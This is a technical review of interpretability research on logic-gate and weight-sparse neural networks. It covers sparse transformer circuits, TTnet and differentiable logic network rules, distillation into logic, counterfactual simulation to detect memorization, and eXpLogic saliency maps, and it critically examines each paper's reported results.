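A reader of cbiddulph's post linked to an older and more general argument, John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). Wentworth's example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make the pavement wet. The diagram looks easy to understand because its nodes are labelled with familiar words. The mathematics doesn't depend on those words, and if random strings replaced them, a reader could no longer learn anything about pavements from it. Wentworth argues that interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and that this task is the same for a node in a logical model as for a neuron.

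The lines of the bleeding classifier's printed neuron were useful only because they contained words like "haemoglobin", which came from the dataset. The checkerboard circuit is easier to interpret than most. Its inputs are neighbouring cells and its output is a colour, so the meanings of both are already known, and a person can work out what the few bits in between stand for.

cbiddulph answered Wentworth's argument by separating two parts of an explanation. One is a label for each part of the network, such as "tree detector", and the other is an account of how the parts affect each other. The second is nearly useless without the first, cbiddulph conceded, but having both is much better, and sparse, exact connections make the second easier to get. The suggested remedy was to combine gates with something like a sparse autoencoder. GateWatch does almost exactly this, and its results support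 the reply for small monitoring tasks.

One reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with the main point but thought the title overstated it, because size affects interpretability. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters can fairly be called more interpretable than one that needs 5,000, but the comparison hardly matters between a trillion parameters and a quadrillion, since neither model is interpretable. This seems the best resolution of the dispute. Logic helps when it makes the model drastically smaller, which it has so far done mostly for problems that were already simple.

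### Sparse language models without gates

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get small, readable circuits from language models while keeping ordinary weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026), they trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, on Python code. They started with a dense network and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left.

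To find circuits, the researchers chose 20 tasks in which the model has to pick one of two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node frozen at its average activation. Among models of equal overall ability, circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits from dense ones.

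The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Removing these nodes from the model ruins its performance on the task.

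A circuit with seven nodes and four connections determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. This average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens (the units of text a model reads) give 0.1, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause it to close a flat list twice. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the model failed as predicted. The unpruned model also failed on long lists.

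Few of the gate circuits have passed a test like this, in which a person stated what the parts compute and the statement predicted new behaviour, including mistakes. The bracket circuit also shows that readability doesn't require Boolean values, because it depends on the size of the average. Gao and colleagues note that some of their features can't be reduced to on and off, so converting these models into gates would take several bits per signal.

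### Cost and faithfulness

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Their circuits had not stayed readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers picked three circuits that seemed simple, and explaining each by hand took about a day. One of the three, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, is only partly explained. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted.

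The circuits are also more connected to the rest of the model than their diagrams show. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts left out of the simplified diagram have another 1,217.

A more serious doubt is whether the model really uses the pruned circuit. Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) replicated the main results, then applied the pruning method to a nonsense task and still found a circuit that performed well. The model presumably had no mechanism for that task, so the search must have built one from parts that normally do something else. In other cases the pruned circuit lacked attention patterns that mattered in the full model, or generalized differently. Minimization with don't-cares has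 a similar problem, since both methods keep whatever works on the chosen examples. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because a prediction about long lists based on that circuit held in the unpruned model.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) use a language model to explain single weights. They test the explanations across the whole training distribution instead of choosing a task.

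Wentworth argues against this approach in the dialogue *Why not just train for interpretability*. He says that choosing an architecture in the hope that it matches the structure of the world is like drawing a map of New York without looking at the city, and that a failed guess gives almost no information about how to improve it. A researcher on the sparse-transformer paper replied that the evidence already rules out the strongest form of this view. Making activations sparse was a crude guess, but it produced features that were more meaningful than individual neurons, and making the connections sparse as well simplified the circuits further. The researcher also called the figure of 100 to 1,000 pessimistic, since the team hadn't tried to make the code efficient, and thought an interpretable model as capable as GPT-3 would be valuable even if it lagged far behind the best models.

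An alternative that takes less compute is to recover something sparse from a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, looks for weights in dense models that connect unrelated features only because they share limited space. Removing these weights might leave a sparse model.

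### Logic inside language models

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), a later paper, replaces part of a transformer language model with real-valued gates for "A and B" and "A but not B". The gates use the same product formulas that gate networks use in training, but the finished model keeps their fractional values. Some of the units detect grammatical conditions that a person can recognize. In parts of the network, however, training softened the operations until they no longer behaved like yes-or-no logic, likely because the gradient of a product vanishes as its inputs approach 0 or 1.

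Fully Boolean language models are still small. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent network that translates sentences with learned gates, but presents it as a route to efficient hardware. In the LessWrong discussion, one user described a small language model that reads text byte by byte and had already been converted into an and-inverter graph, though the tools to simplify and analyse it were still being built.

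## TTnet and differentiable logic networks: circuits written as rules

A formula is easier to read than a netlist if it is short and its inputs have names. A program can rewrite a trained TTnet or differentiable logic network (DLN) as such formulas. Both kinds of network work on tables whose columns are inputs such as a person's age or a blood test, and TTnet also works on images.

### From a filter to a formula

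TTnet, short for Truth Table net, is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across an image or along a row of data. In *A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2022) limit each filter to 16 input bits and one output bit. As in LogicNets, the weights stay fractional, and after training a program lists each filter's truth table, here of at most 65,536 rows. The program then minimizes the table with the Quine–McCluskey procedure.

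Their simplest example is a filter with four inputs and the weights 10, −1, 3 and −5, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum is positive. Its truth table reduces to

x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃).

If x₀ is 1, the sum is positive whatever the other inputs are. Otherwise x₂ has to be 1 and x₃ has to be 0. x₁ does not appear because its weight of −1 is too small to change the sign of any sum.

To turn the formula into a rule, the program replaces the variables with column names. Suppose the columns record whether a person is over 34, is male, went to university, is married, was born in the US and was born in France. At its first position the filter reads the first four columns, which gives

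over 34 OR (university AND NOT married).

The filter therefore outputs 1 for everyone over 34, and for younger people who went to university and aren't married. It then moves two columns to the right and gives "university OR (born in the US AND NOT born in France)". Nobody is born in both countries, so "NOT born in France" is redundant. Benamira and colleagues remove such redundancies by adding human knowledge to the truth table, which in effect makes the impossible rows don't-cares.

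Each rule is easy to read, but it is a little strange that being over 34 plays the same role in one rule as university does in the other, only because of the order of the columns. Sliding a filter makes sense for images because an edge looks the same anywhere in the picture, but the columns of a table usually have no natural order.

Most TTnet filters have two layers of weights with a nonlinear step between them. In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues show one with 20 weights whose truth table reduces to a single product, so the output is 1 only when x₃ is 1 and the other three inputs are 0. Minimization reveals this rule, which is hard to see in the weights. The procedure finds the smallest two-level formula for filters with up to 12 input bits. For 13 to 16 bits, another program finds a compact formula that may not be the smallest.

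The whole network is harder to read than one filter. In deeper layers, the variables in a formula are the outputs of other formulas, and the last layer adds up the results with learned weights. TT-rules, a version for tabular data, keeps the model smaller. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* limits its filters to nine input bits, and *A New Interpretable Neural Network-Based Rule Model for Healthcare Decision Making* (2023) describes how the program then removes correlated rules and draws the rest as decision diagrams. Benamira, Guérand and Peyrin (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Model With Truth Tables*, report 84% accuracy with five rules on the Adult dataset, which uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Always answering "no" would be right about 76% of the time.

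### Small formulas, enormous circuits

A network can be large even when its filters have short formulas. TTnet reportedly reaches 97.23% accuracy on MNIST with about 46,000 gates, and 70.75% on CIFAR-10 with about 189 million. The MNIST circuit is about the same size as the 48,000-gate network that Petersen and colleagues trained in 2022, and slightly less accurate. The CIFAR-10 circuit has about 4,000 times as many gates as the MNIST circuit, and about 60 times as many as the convolutional gate network that reached 71.01% in 2024.

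As with PixLUT, understanding one small filter doesn't explain how the whole network labels a picture. But TTnet trains on CIFAR-10 in less than an hour, and it scales to full ImageNet, where it reaches 41% accuracy.

The formulas are more clearly useful for verification. A SAT solver can search for a small change to an image that alters its label, and if none exists, the label is provably safe from changes of that size.

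Benamira and colleagues report that this takes about 10 milliseconds, compared with about 100 seconds for α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier for ordinary networks. The two programs checked different networks, so the 10,000-fold difference comes largely from building a network that is easy to check. TTnet was also faster to verify than binarized networks in all their tests, and more robust when the allowed changes were small.

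### Learning thresholds, gates and wires

Chang Yue and Niraj Jha of Princeton University designed differentiable logic networks (DLNs) for tabular data. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) builds on the gate networks of Petersen and colleagues, which need binary inputs and keep their initial random wiring.

- **Thresholds.** Each measurement gets four or six comparisons, such as "age > 52". During training a smooth S-shaped curve stands in for the yes-or-no answer, so gradient descent can move the threshold. If it moves outside the range of the data, the comparison is always true or always false and drops out. A measurement that loses all its comparisons no longer affects the result.
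- **Gates.** Each node learns a mixture of two-input gates and keeps the most probable one, as in the earlier networks. Yue and Jha usually offer it eight gates instead of all 16.
- **Connections.** Each gate input learns a similar mixture of eight candidate signals and keeps the strongest. Training alternates between the wiring and the other two parts, holding one fixed while the other changes.

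The network finally scores each class by counting the rules in its favor, as in the earlier gate networks, except that a rule can count more than once. The algebra program SymPy then simplifies the formulas, which serves as logic minimization in this method.

Across 20 datasets, DLNs had the best average rank of eight methods, 2.3, compared with 4.2 for ordinary neural networks. The ranks use balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that common ones don't dominate. DLNs did badly at recognizing letters of the alphabet from 16 measurements, scoring 69.1% against 94.7% for an ordinary network. Yue and Jha suspect that rules don't suit this task, since decision trees also did badly on it.

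A later version predicts numbers instead of classes, so its rules have fractional weights. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) reports an average R² (the share of variation a model explains) of 0.810 for this version over 15 datasets. Single decision trees averaged 0.777, and XGBoost, which combines many trees, averaged 0.852.

### A diagnosis by eight votes to seven

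The learned circuits in these papers appear as diagrams. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* also puts one decision into words. The network uses four of 12 features to detect hepatitis C, with a balanced accuracy of 93.63%. For one patient, "disease" gets eight votes and "healthy" gets seven. Tracing the votes for "disease" back to the inputs gives

ALP > 40.62 AND AST ≤ 55.09 AND GGT ≤ 36.22.

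The three abbreviations stand for enzymes that doctors measure in blood to check the liver. The network classifies this patient as diseased because the first enzyme is above its limit and the other two are below theirs.

The formula is short, and a doctor would understand every term. But liver damage usually raises AST and GGT, and someone with a healthy liver could easily meet all three conditions. The formula lists only the conditions that added votes for "disease". The patient got this diagnosis because "healthy" got only seven votes, and the formula doesn't show why. Decision diagrams provide explanations called sufficient reasons, which avoid this problem because they must guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are.

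Counting votes also makes the rules harder to simplify. The traced conditions include both ALP > 40.16 and ALP > 40.62. The first would be redundant if the two were joined by AND, but both can affect a vote count, because a patient with an ALP of 40.4 meets only the first.

### Time series

A DLN needs a fixed number of inputs, so it can't take a heartbeat or motion recording directly. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification*, Yue and Jha (2025) summarize each series with standard statistics, then train the network on them. They tested this method on 51 datasets. The table gives the results with the 40 most useful statistics from the TSFresh library.

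| Classifier | Mean accuracy | Best of ten runs | Gate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 72.3% | 74.9% | 901 |
| Random forest | 79.2% | 80.9% | 117,000 |
| Support vector machine | 79.5% | 80.9% | 24.3 million |
| DLN | 78.7% | 81.1% | 63,700 |

The DLN leads only in the "best of ten" column, where the best run is chosen by its accuracy on the test data. This favours the method whose results vary most between runs. In the average run, the DLN is slightly less accurate than a random forest but needs about half as many operations. MultiRocket, a specialized method, reaches 85.1% accuracy with 246 million operations.

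The operation counts leave out the statistics, which take far longer to compute than the logic. On an ordinary processor, the 40 statistics take about 11.5 milliseconds per series and the DLN takes 24 microseconds, so making the circuit smaller would hardly speed up the whole system. The statistics also limit what a person can learn from the rules. On one dataset, a DLN reached 99.8% with eight inputs, but each input summarizes a whole recording. To understand a rule, a reader has to know what each statistic measures, and even then the rule may not show which moment in the recording mattered.

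### Distilling an ordinary network into logic

Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, is the most direct test of whether a logic network can reproduce what a neural network has learned. In the *Knowledge Distillation* study, Hee Yun Suh and Jha used an ordinary three-layer network with 128 neurons per hidden layer as the teacher and a DLN as the student.

A label says only "diseased". The teacher might instead give a patient an 80% chance of disease and a 20% chance of being healthy, which also tells the student that the case is not clear-cut. The student minimizes

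α · T² · KL(teacher ‖ student) + (1 − α) · CE(label, student).

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, CE measures how badly the student predicts the true label, and α sets the balance between them. A higher T makes both sets of probabilities less extreme, so the student can learn from the teacher's smaller ones.

Suh and Jha tried four variants on the same 20 datasets as the original DLN paper. These are each variant's average accuracy and median number of operations (comparisons, gates and additions) per prediction.

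| Model | Mean accuracy | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 85.5% | 16,500 |
| DLN without a teacher | 76.9% | 124 |
| Distilled, fixed architecture, grid of α and T | 77.9% | 116 |
| Distilled, architecture, α and T tuned together | 77.1% | 110 |
| Distilled only while learning connections | 76.9% | 83 |
| Distilled only while learning gates and thresholds | 76.4% | 70 |

So the best variant gains one percentage point, and the students stay small. The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points comes from picking the best of the four variants for each dataset. That gain was on a liver dataset, where one variant raised accuracy from 59.4% to 74.9% and the other three reached between 59.9% and 64.0%.

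Even the one-point gain is doubtful. In Yue and Jha's 2024 paper, DLNs trained without a teacher also averaged 77.9% on these datasets. The two studies may have split the data differently, but the comparison suggests that results vary between experiments by as much as distillation improves them.

The teacher's lead may be exaggerated too. The teacher scores 94.9% on a stroke dataset, where the neural networks in the 2024 paper had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. The teacher's column probably shows ordinary accuracy, which is high for any model that nearly always predicts "no stroke".

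Distillation did save time in one test. On the Adult dataset, a normal search for a good DLN took 13 hours and reached 82.64%. With a teacher, Suh and Jha skipped the search and reached 82.60% in about three hours.

The study doesn't report how often student and teacher agree, so it doesn't justify treating a student's rules as an explanation of its teacher. On the letters dataset, the teacher scores 97.0% and the best student 75.5%, so their answers differ on at least 21.5% of cases.

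### Four rules for breast cancer

In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie use a different method to get even shorter rules. They train a neural network on medical data, then train a decision tree to imitate it. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, and they compile the rules into a fixed logic network. They then choose which rules to delete by measuring how accuracy changes without each one and by using Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a result among the rules that contributed to it.

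| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
| Rules chosen by Shapley value | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

Deleting ten of the 14 breast cancer rules raised accuracy from 89% to 92%, but it also changed the function, so it was not function-preserving minimization. The researchers also seem to have judged the deletions on the test data, since the accuracies they report for single deletions are all multiples of 1/171, and 171 is 30% of the 569 cases, a typical size for a test set. In a set of 171 cases, the gain is about five patients.

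The four rules are short enough for anyone to read. The paper's list of rule lengths gives a total of 12 conditions, an average of three per rule, but its summary table gives an average of six. A readable rule can still be a poor one. One of the eight diabetes rules predicts diabetes from the patient's level of education alone. An earlier screening step had marked this rule for removal, but it stayed in because of its Shapley value.

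Alsowail and colleagues say that the tree only approximates the neural network. They define fidelity as the share of cases on which the two agree, but they don't report its value. Their "structural guarantee" means that the final model can't depart from its own rules, which is true of any list of rules. They also don't report how well a tree trained directly on the patients' diagnoses would do. If it did equally well, the neural network would add nothing to the rules.

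### Are the rules easier to read than a decision tree?

Decision trees are the natural baseline for these methods because people already use them when they want a model they can follow. In the 2024 tests, Yue and Jha's DLNs were more accurate than single trees on all 20 datasets, with a median lead of 3.1 percentage points. But the trees were much smaller, with a median of about 16 parameters compared with 188 for the DLNs. To classify one case, a tree needed between one and six comparisons on average, while a DLN needed between 39 and 422 operations. Yue and Jha don't compare the two at equal size, so their results can't show that logic gates are a more readable way to reach a given accuracy.

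The final vote probably affects readability more than the gates do. A reader of a tree follows one path and can ignore the rest, whereas a reader of a DLN or TTnet has to evaluate every rule and add up the results. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, trained networks to tell from a finished game of tic-tac-toe whether X had won. The rule has eight products of three terms, one product for each line on the board. Their network, which uses only AND, OR and NOT, recovered it exactly, while a rival method that ends in a weighted sum spread it over many partial rules. Tic-tac-toe has an exact logical rule to find, but a disease may not, so for medical data a vote among imperfect rules could well be more accurate than any single formula.

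The meaning of the inputs matters at least as much. Benamira and colleagues concede in a footnote that TTnet, like a shallow decision tree, is interpretable only if its input features are. The rule "this pixel is dark and the next one isn't" is as short and exact as "systolic pressure below 100", but it describes only a tiny part of the image. The same kind of filter produced the five rules for the Adult dataset and the 189-million-gate circuit for CIFAR-10, but a person can check only the five rules.

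The case that these rules are readable still rests on arguments about what people ought to find easy to read. Yue and Jha's papers on classification and time series, the distillation study and the clinical project report no experiment in which a doctor or anyone else used the rules to predict a model's answers or find its mistakes.

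## Counterfactual simulation and eXpLogic: analysing a circuit by program

An ordinary image classifier can turn into a circuit of tens of millions of gates, which a person can't check as they could four rules about breast cancer. A program can still run such a circuit on thousands of inputs, change some of its signals and record the effect. Counterfactual simulation does this to estimate how much a whole model has memorized. eXpLogic traces a single decision back through the gates to the pixels that influenced it.

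### Signals that single out one example

A model overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. The usual check is to hold back some data as a test set. Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2020), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, looked for a check that needs only the model and its training data. They imagine Arthur, who has a public dataset and no other examples, and Merlin, who delivers a model without revealing how he built it. Arthur can't distinguish a good classifier from a table that stores every answer if he can only run the model on the public data, but he can look at the signals inside the circuit if Merlin hands it over.

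A circuit that memorizes the MNIST training set compares the input with each of the 60,000 training images and outputs the stored label when one matches. Each comparison has its own wire, which is 1 for one training image and 0 for all the others. Chatterjee and Mishchenko call a value l-rare if a signal takes it at most l times on the training set, so the value 1 on each of these wires is 1-rare.

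Counterfactual simulation runs the training examples through the circuit twice. In the first pass, the program counts how often each signal is 0 and how often it is 1. In the second, whenever a signal takes a rare value, the program passes the opposite value on to the next gates. The training accuracy lost between the two passes measures overfitting. In the circuit that stores the answers, no image matches a stored one any more, so every image gets the default label 0 and accuracy falls from 100% to about 10%.

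A rare value matters only if it can affect the circuit's output. If the wire leads to an AND gate whose other input is 0, flipping the wire's value doesn't change the gate's output. The method therefore measures lost accuracy instead of counting rare values.

In a small example, the training set is all eight combinations of a, b and c. The label equals a, except that 010 is mislabelled as 1. A circuit that stores the answers has one product for each of the five rows labelled 1. Each product is 1 only once, so the second pass sets all five to 0, and the circuit is right only on the three rows labelled 0. The circuit a + a′bc′ computes the rule and adds the mislabelled row as an exception. Its only 1-rare signal is a′bc′. With that signal set to 0, the output is a, so the circuit gets only the mislabelled row wrong.

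Flipping every rare value of a signal replaces the signal with a constant. Kresse and colleagues pruned near-constant gates in much the same way, but they wanted to preserve accuracy, while Chatterjee and Mishchenko measured the loss in accuracy.

### Networks, forests and noise

Chatterjee and Mishchenko trained three networks of the same design on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and compiled them into circuits of 35 to 52 million gates. Analysing one circuit typically took less than ten minutes. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

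| Network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy lost at l = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 97% | 97% | 1.4% |
| 100 epochs | 99.90% | 98.24% | about 20% |
| 300 epochs, shuffled labels | 91.27% | 9.73% | about 45% |

The ranking is right, which is impressive for a method that uses no information about the circuit being a neural network. The sizes of the losses are harder to interpret. The 100-epoch network loses 20%, yet its accuracy is only 1.66 percentage points lower on new images than on training images, and it is a better classifier than the two-epoch network. A large loss therefore suggests that some of the training accuracy depends on rare signals, but it isn't a reason to reject the model.

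A second experiment used 38 networks trained on MNIST with half of the labels randomized. The networks with more training started out more accurate and lost accuracy faster, and all the accuracy curves crossed at about 50%. When only a third of the labels were wrong, the curves crossed near two thirds. Chatterjee and Mishchenko explain that the networks learn the correctly labelled images first and the corrupted ones later. The corrupted images involve more rare signals, so the simulation reduces accuracy on them first, while accuracy on the others remains.

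Random noise was less useful for telling the networks apart. When the program flipped each signal in the circuit with a small fixed probability, the 100-epoch network did not lose accuracy faster than the two-epoch one. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, had more success adding noise to the activations of whole neurons in an image classifier. They measured how much noise it took before the original label came up in at most half of the runs. The more training labels they had randomized, the less noise it took. Noise on the inputs or the weights showed no consistent pattern. But their networks differed in the share of random training labels, which is a coarser difference than two versus 100 epochs of training on correct labels.

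Counterfactual simulation works less well for comparing different kinds of model. Chatterjee and Mishchenko trained two random forests of ten trees each, one on the real labels and one on shuffled labels. As expected, the shuffled forest lost accuracy faster than the real one. But it lost accuracy more slowly than the two-epoch neural network, even though that network hardly overfits.

This is because, when a tree is converted to a circuit, both branches below a test compute a result for every image, including images that the tests higher up send elsewhere. So a leaf that holds a single training image doesn't necessarily create a signal unique to that image. Merlin could exploit this by storing all the answers in a tree whose tests each split the images roughly in half. Arthur would find few rare values and might accept a model that had only memorized the answers. A stricter definition, which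 carries counts forward through the circuit, worked better on forests in preliminary experiments.

The forest results also weaken one of the paper's main conclusions. In the neural network trained on shuffled labels, 54,094 of the 60,000 training images produced no 1-rare value. Chatterjee and Mishchenko conclude that gradient descent finds common patterns even in random data and does not memorize by "brute force". The network clearly doesn't have a separate detector for each image, but it may have memorized them in another way, since a balanced tree can store every answer with few rare signals.

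Later work has also tried to detect overfitting without the training data. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, shuffle the entries of a layer's weight matrix and look for eigenvalues that are too large for a random matrix. In one layer of a small MNIST network, they found none while the network generalized well and nine after long overtraining had ruined its test accuracy. But some of these outliers are harmless. The method also needs the weights, so Arthur couldn't apply it to a netlist alone.

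### The same function in a different circuit

The same network can compile to many circuits with different internal signals. Chatterjee and Mishchenko tested the effect of this by recompiling their three networks, once with a more basic kind of multiplier and once without XOR gates. The functions stayed the same, but the accuracy losses changed. More overfit networks still lost more accuracy than less overfit ones compiled the same way, but the order could reverse when the networks were compiled differently. At l = 256, for example, the two-epoch network with basic multipliers did worse than the 100-epoch network without XOR gates.

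In a simple example, the function is just a and the training set contains all eight inputs. A circuit that implements it as a single wire has no rare signals. If the circuit is instead built as abc + ab′c + abc′ + ab′c′, each of the four products is 1 for only one input, and the simulation reduces the circuit to a constant 0.

Minimizing every circuit before the test would turn those four products back into a wire, but it can also hide memorization. In the example with the mislabelled row, a minimizer would shorten a + a′bc′ to a + bc′, because a′ is redundant there. The product bc′ is 1 on both 010 and 110, so it is no longer 1-rare.

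| Circuit | 1-rare signals | Rows still right after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Five products, one for each row labelled 1 | all five products | 3 of 8 |
| a + a′bc′ | a′bc′ | 7 of 8 |
| a + bc′ | none | 8 of 8 |

All three circuits compute the same function, including on the mislabelled row, so they would do equally well on new data. Raising l to 2 exposes the exception in the last circuit, but in a real circuit nobody knows in advance how large l needs to be.

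Converting every circuit to an ordered decision diagram would solve the problem in principle, but Chatterjee and Mishchenko think building the diagrams would take far too much computation. They are surely right for these networks, given how large the diagrams of even tiny binarized networks became. They also doubt that light optimization would be enough. As a compromise, they treat the circuit as a certificate and leave Merlin to find the most convincing one. This keeps a good model from being judged by a bad circuit, but the balanced tree shows that Merlin can still mislead Arthur.

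Looking for gates inside an ordinary neural network leads to even more ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. They found 85 parts that could each do the task alone, and on average the neurons in each part could be consistently labelled as logic gates in 536 ways. As they increased the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. A network trained as gates avoids this particular problem because its netlist specifies what each node computes, although many other netlists could compute the same function.

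### Tracing a decision through the gates

eXpLogic works directly on the netlist of a trained gate network. Wormald, Koblah and colleagues (2025), in *eXpLogic*, used a small network of the 2022 type, with two layers of 2,500 gates, on black-and-white MNIST digits of 20 by 20 pixels. It reached 91.2% accuracy, averaged over five training runs. Each digit has 250 output gates, and each of those depends on at most four pixels.

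To explain one decision, the program starts at the output for a digit and works backwards. At each gate, it follows the inputs whose current values support the result and keeps track of inversions along the way. When it reaches a pixel, it records whether the pixel helped by being on or by being off. Gates that always output 0 or 1 block the path. Adding up the signs from all paths gives a saliency map, an image that shows which pixels counted for the digit. (In the published pseudocode, inverted paths can never pass the threshold for single images, so the program that made the maps presumably differs slightly.)

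The same search can show what a digit's output responds to in general. It uses how often each gate is 1 over a set of images, rather than the signals from one image, and averages the maps for many thresholds. The maps for 0 and 1 look like average digits. The output for 2 tends to respond to bright pixels near the bottom.

For one correctly classified 2, the map marks 95 of the 400 pixels. In another case, the network misclassified an 8 as a 2, and the map marks the dark centre of the 8. Such clues are useful for debugging, and the role of dark pixels is easy to miss in an ordinary heat map.

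Wormald and colleagues say that the maps show "the exact set of inputs responsible for a decision". This is too strong, because each map covers the votes for one digit and the decision also depends on the votes for the other nine. Unlike a sufficient reason from a decision diagram, a map does not guarantee the label when its pixels stay fixed.

They also depend on the circuit. On input 010, a trace through a + bc′ marks b and c, but a trace through a + a′bc′, which computes the same function, also marks a. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) made it a basic requirement that equivalent networks get identical explanations, and introduced the Integrated Gradients method, which was designed to satisfy it. This method doesn't fully solve the problem for gates, because it uses values between 0 and 1. For a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0, the usual product formulas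 give 1 for a + bc′ and 0.75 for a + a′bc′, so the two circuits are equivalent only on bits.

Any map with one number per pixel also represents combinations of inputs poorly. If a circuit computes XOR as ab′ + a′b, a supports the output along one path and opposes it along the other, and these contributions can cancel in a general map even though a is essential. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested established saliency methods on artificial data with known logical rules in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. None captured all the necessary information in every case, and scores for pairs of inputs helped to distinguish different logical relations.

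### How far an image has to move

Wormald and colleagues propose a measure called SwitchDist to compare saliency maps. The program treats a map as a direction, moves the image in small steps the opposite way, and records the distance at which the predicted digit changes. A map that identifies the right pixels should give a shorter distance. If the program fully flipped k pixels, the distance would be the square root of k, so a distance of 5.9 corresponds to about 35 flipped pixels and 7.9 to about 62.

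The comparison includes Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient of the class score. These results come from changing both the bright and dark pixels that the map marks as important.

| Direction | Mean SwitchDist | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.9 | 92.1% |
| Plain gradient | 12.8 | 69.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| eXpLogic, one map per image | 5.9 | 91.2% |
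| eXpLogic, one map per digit | 5.6 | 92.0% |

eXpLogic beats both gradient methods easily, but so does a random direction. The more informative comparison is with the random direction, and there eXpLogic's distance is about 25% shorter. The mean seems to cover only images whose label changed, since one method that never changed a label has no value at all. This makes the figures for the gradient methods hard to compare with the rest. Their spread is also so large that some distances must exceed 20, the distance for flipping all 400 pixels, so some of the altered images had pixel values that no real image can have.

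In the last two rows, a map that is the same for every image of a digit did slightly better than a map made for the particular image. By this measure, the detail about the individual image added nothing, which raises a doubt about the explanations of single decisions.

Changing only the important dark pixels switched the label for 80% of images, compared with 25% for the important bright pixels. Wormald and colleagues suggest that the network may rely heavily on the absence of ink, or that eXpLogic may be better at finding important dark pixels than bright ones.

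### An 87% smaller network that runs 8% faster

The trace also identifies gates that the network doesn't use for a given digit. Wormald and colleagues deleted them to make ten "MiniNets", each of which decides only whether an image shows one particular digit. According to the abstract, this reduced the network's size by 87% and its running time by 8%, but lowered accuracy by 3.8%. The detailed results give reductions of 86% in size and 10% in running time.

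Most of the size reduction comes from the wiring. The 250 output gates for a digit take input from at most 500 first-layer gates. Together with the node for the final count, these make up at most 751 of the network's 5,010 nodes, so deleting everything else shrinks the network by at least 85%, whatever the gates have learned. Recognizing all ten digits this way would take ten MiniNets, which together have more gates than the original network.

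The accuracy loss is also more serious than it sounds, because only about one image in ten shows any given digit, so always answering "no" is about 90% accurate. The full network scores 98% on these yes-or-no questions and the MiniNets average 94.8%, so the MiniNets make more than twice as many errors. The MiniNet for 8 scores 90.4%, and nearly half of the images it accepts are not 8s.

Running time fell much less than the number of gates, which suggests that evaluating gates takes up little of it. If the time is a fixed overhead plus a part proportional to the number of gates, saving 10% by removing 86% of the gates would mean that the gates account for about 12% of the total, or some 40 of the original 337 microseconds. The overhead would include starting each operation and moving data. Petersen and colleagues' much larger MNIST networks averaged less than a microsecond per image, so 5,010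 gates can't need 337 microseconds by themselves. On a chip, a MiniNet would save area, but the delay might not fall much either, because a signal would still have to pass through two layers of gates and a counter.

### Knowing which parts matter

Counterfactual simulation describes a property of the whole model, and eXpLogic describes the evidence for one output. Neither recovers the procedure the circuit uses to get from pixels to a digit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) draws the same distinction for language models, between a graph of which parts influence which others and an explanation of the computation.

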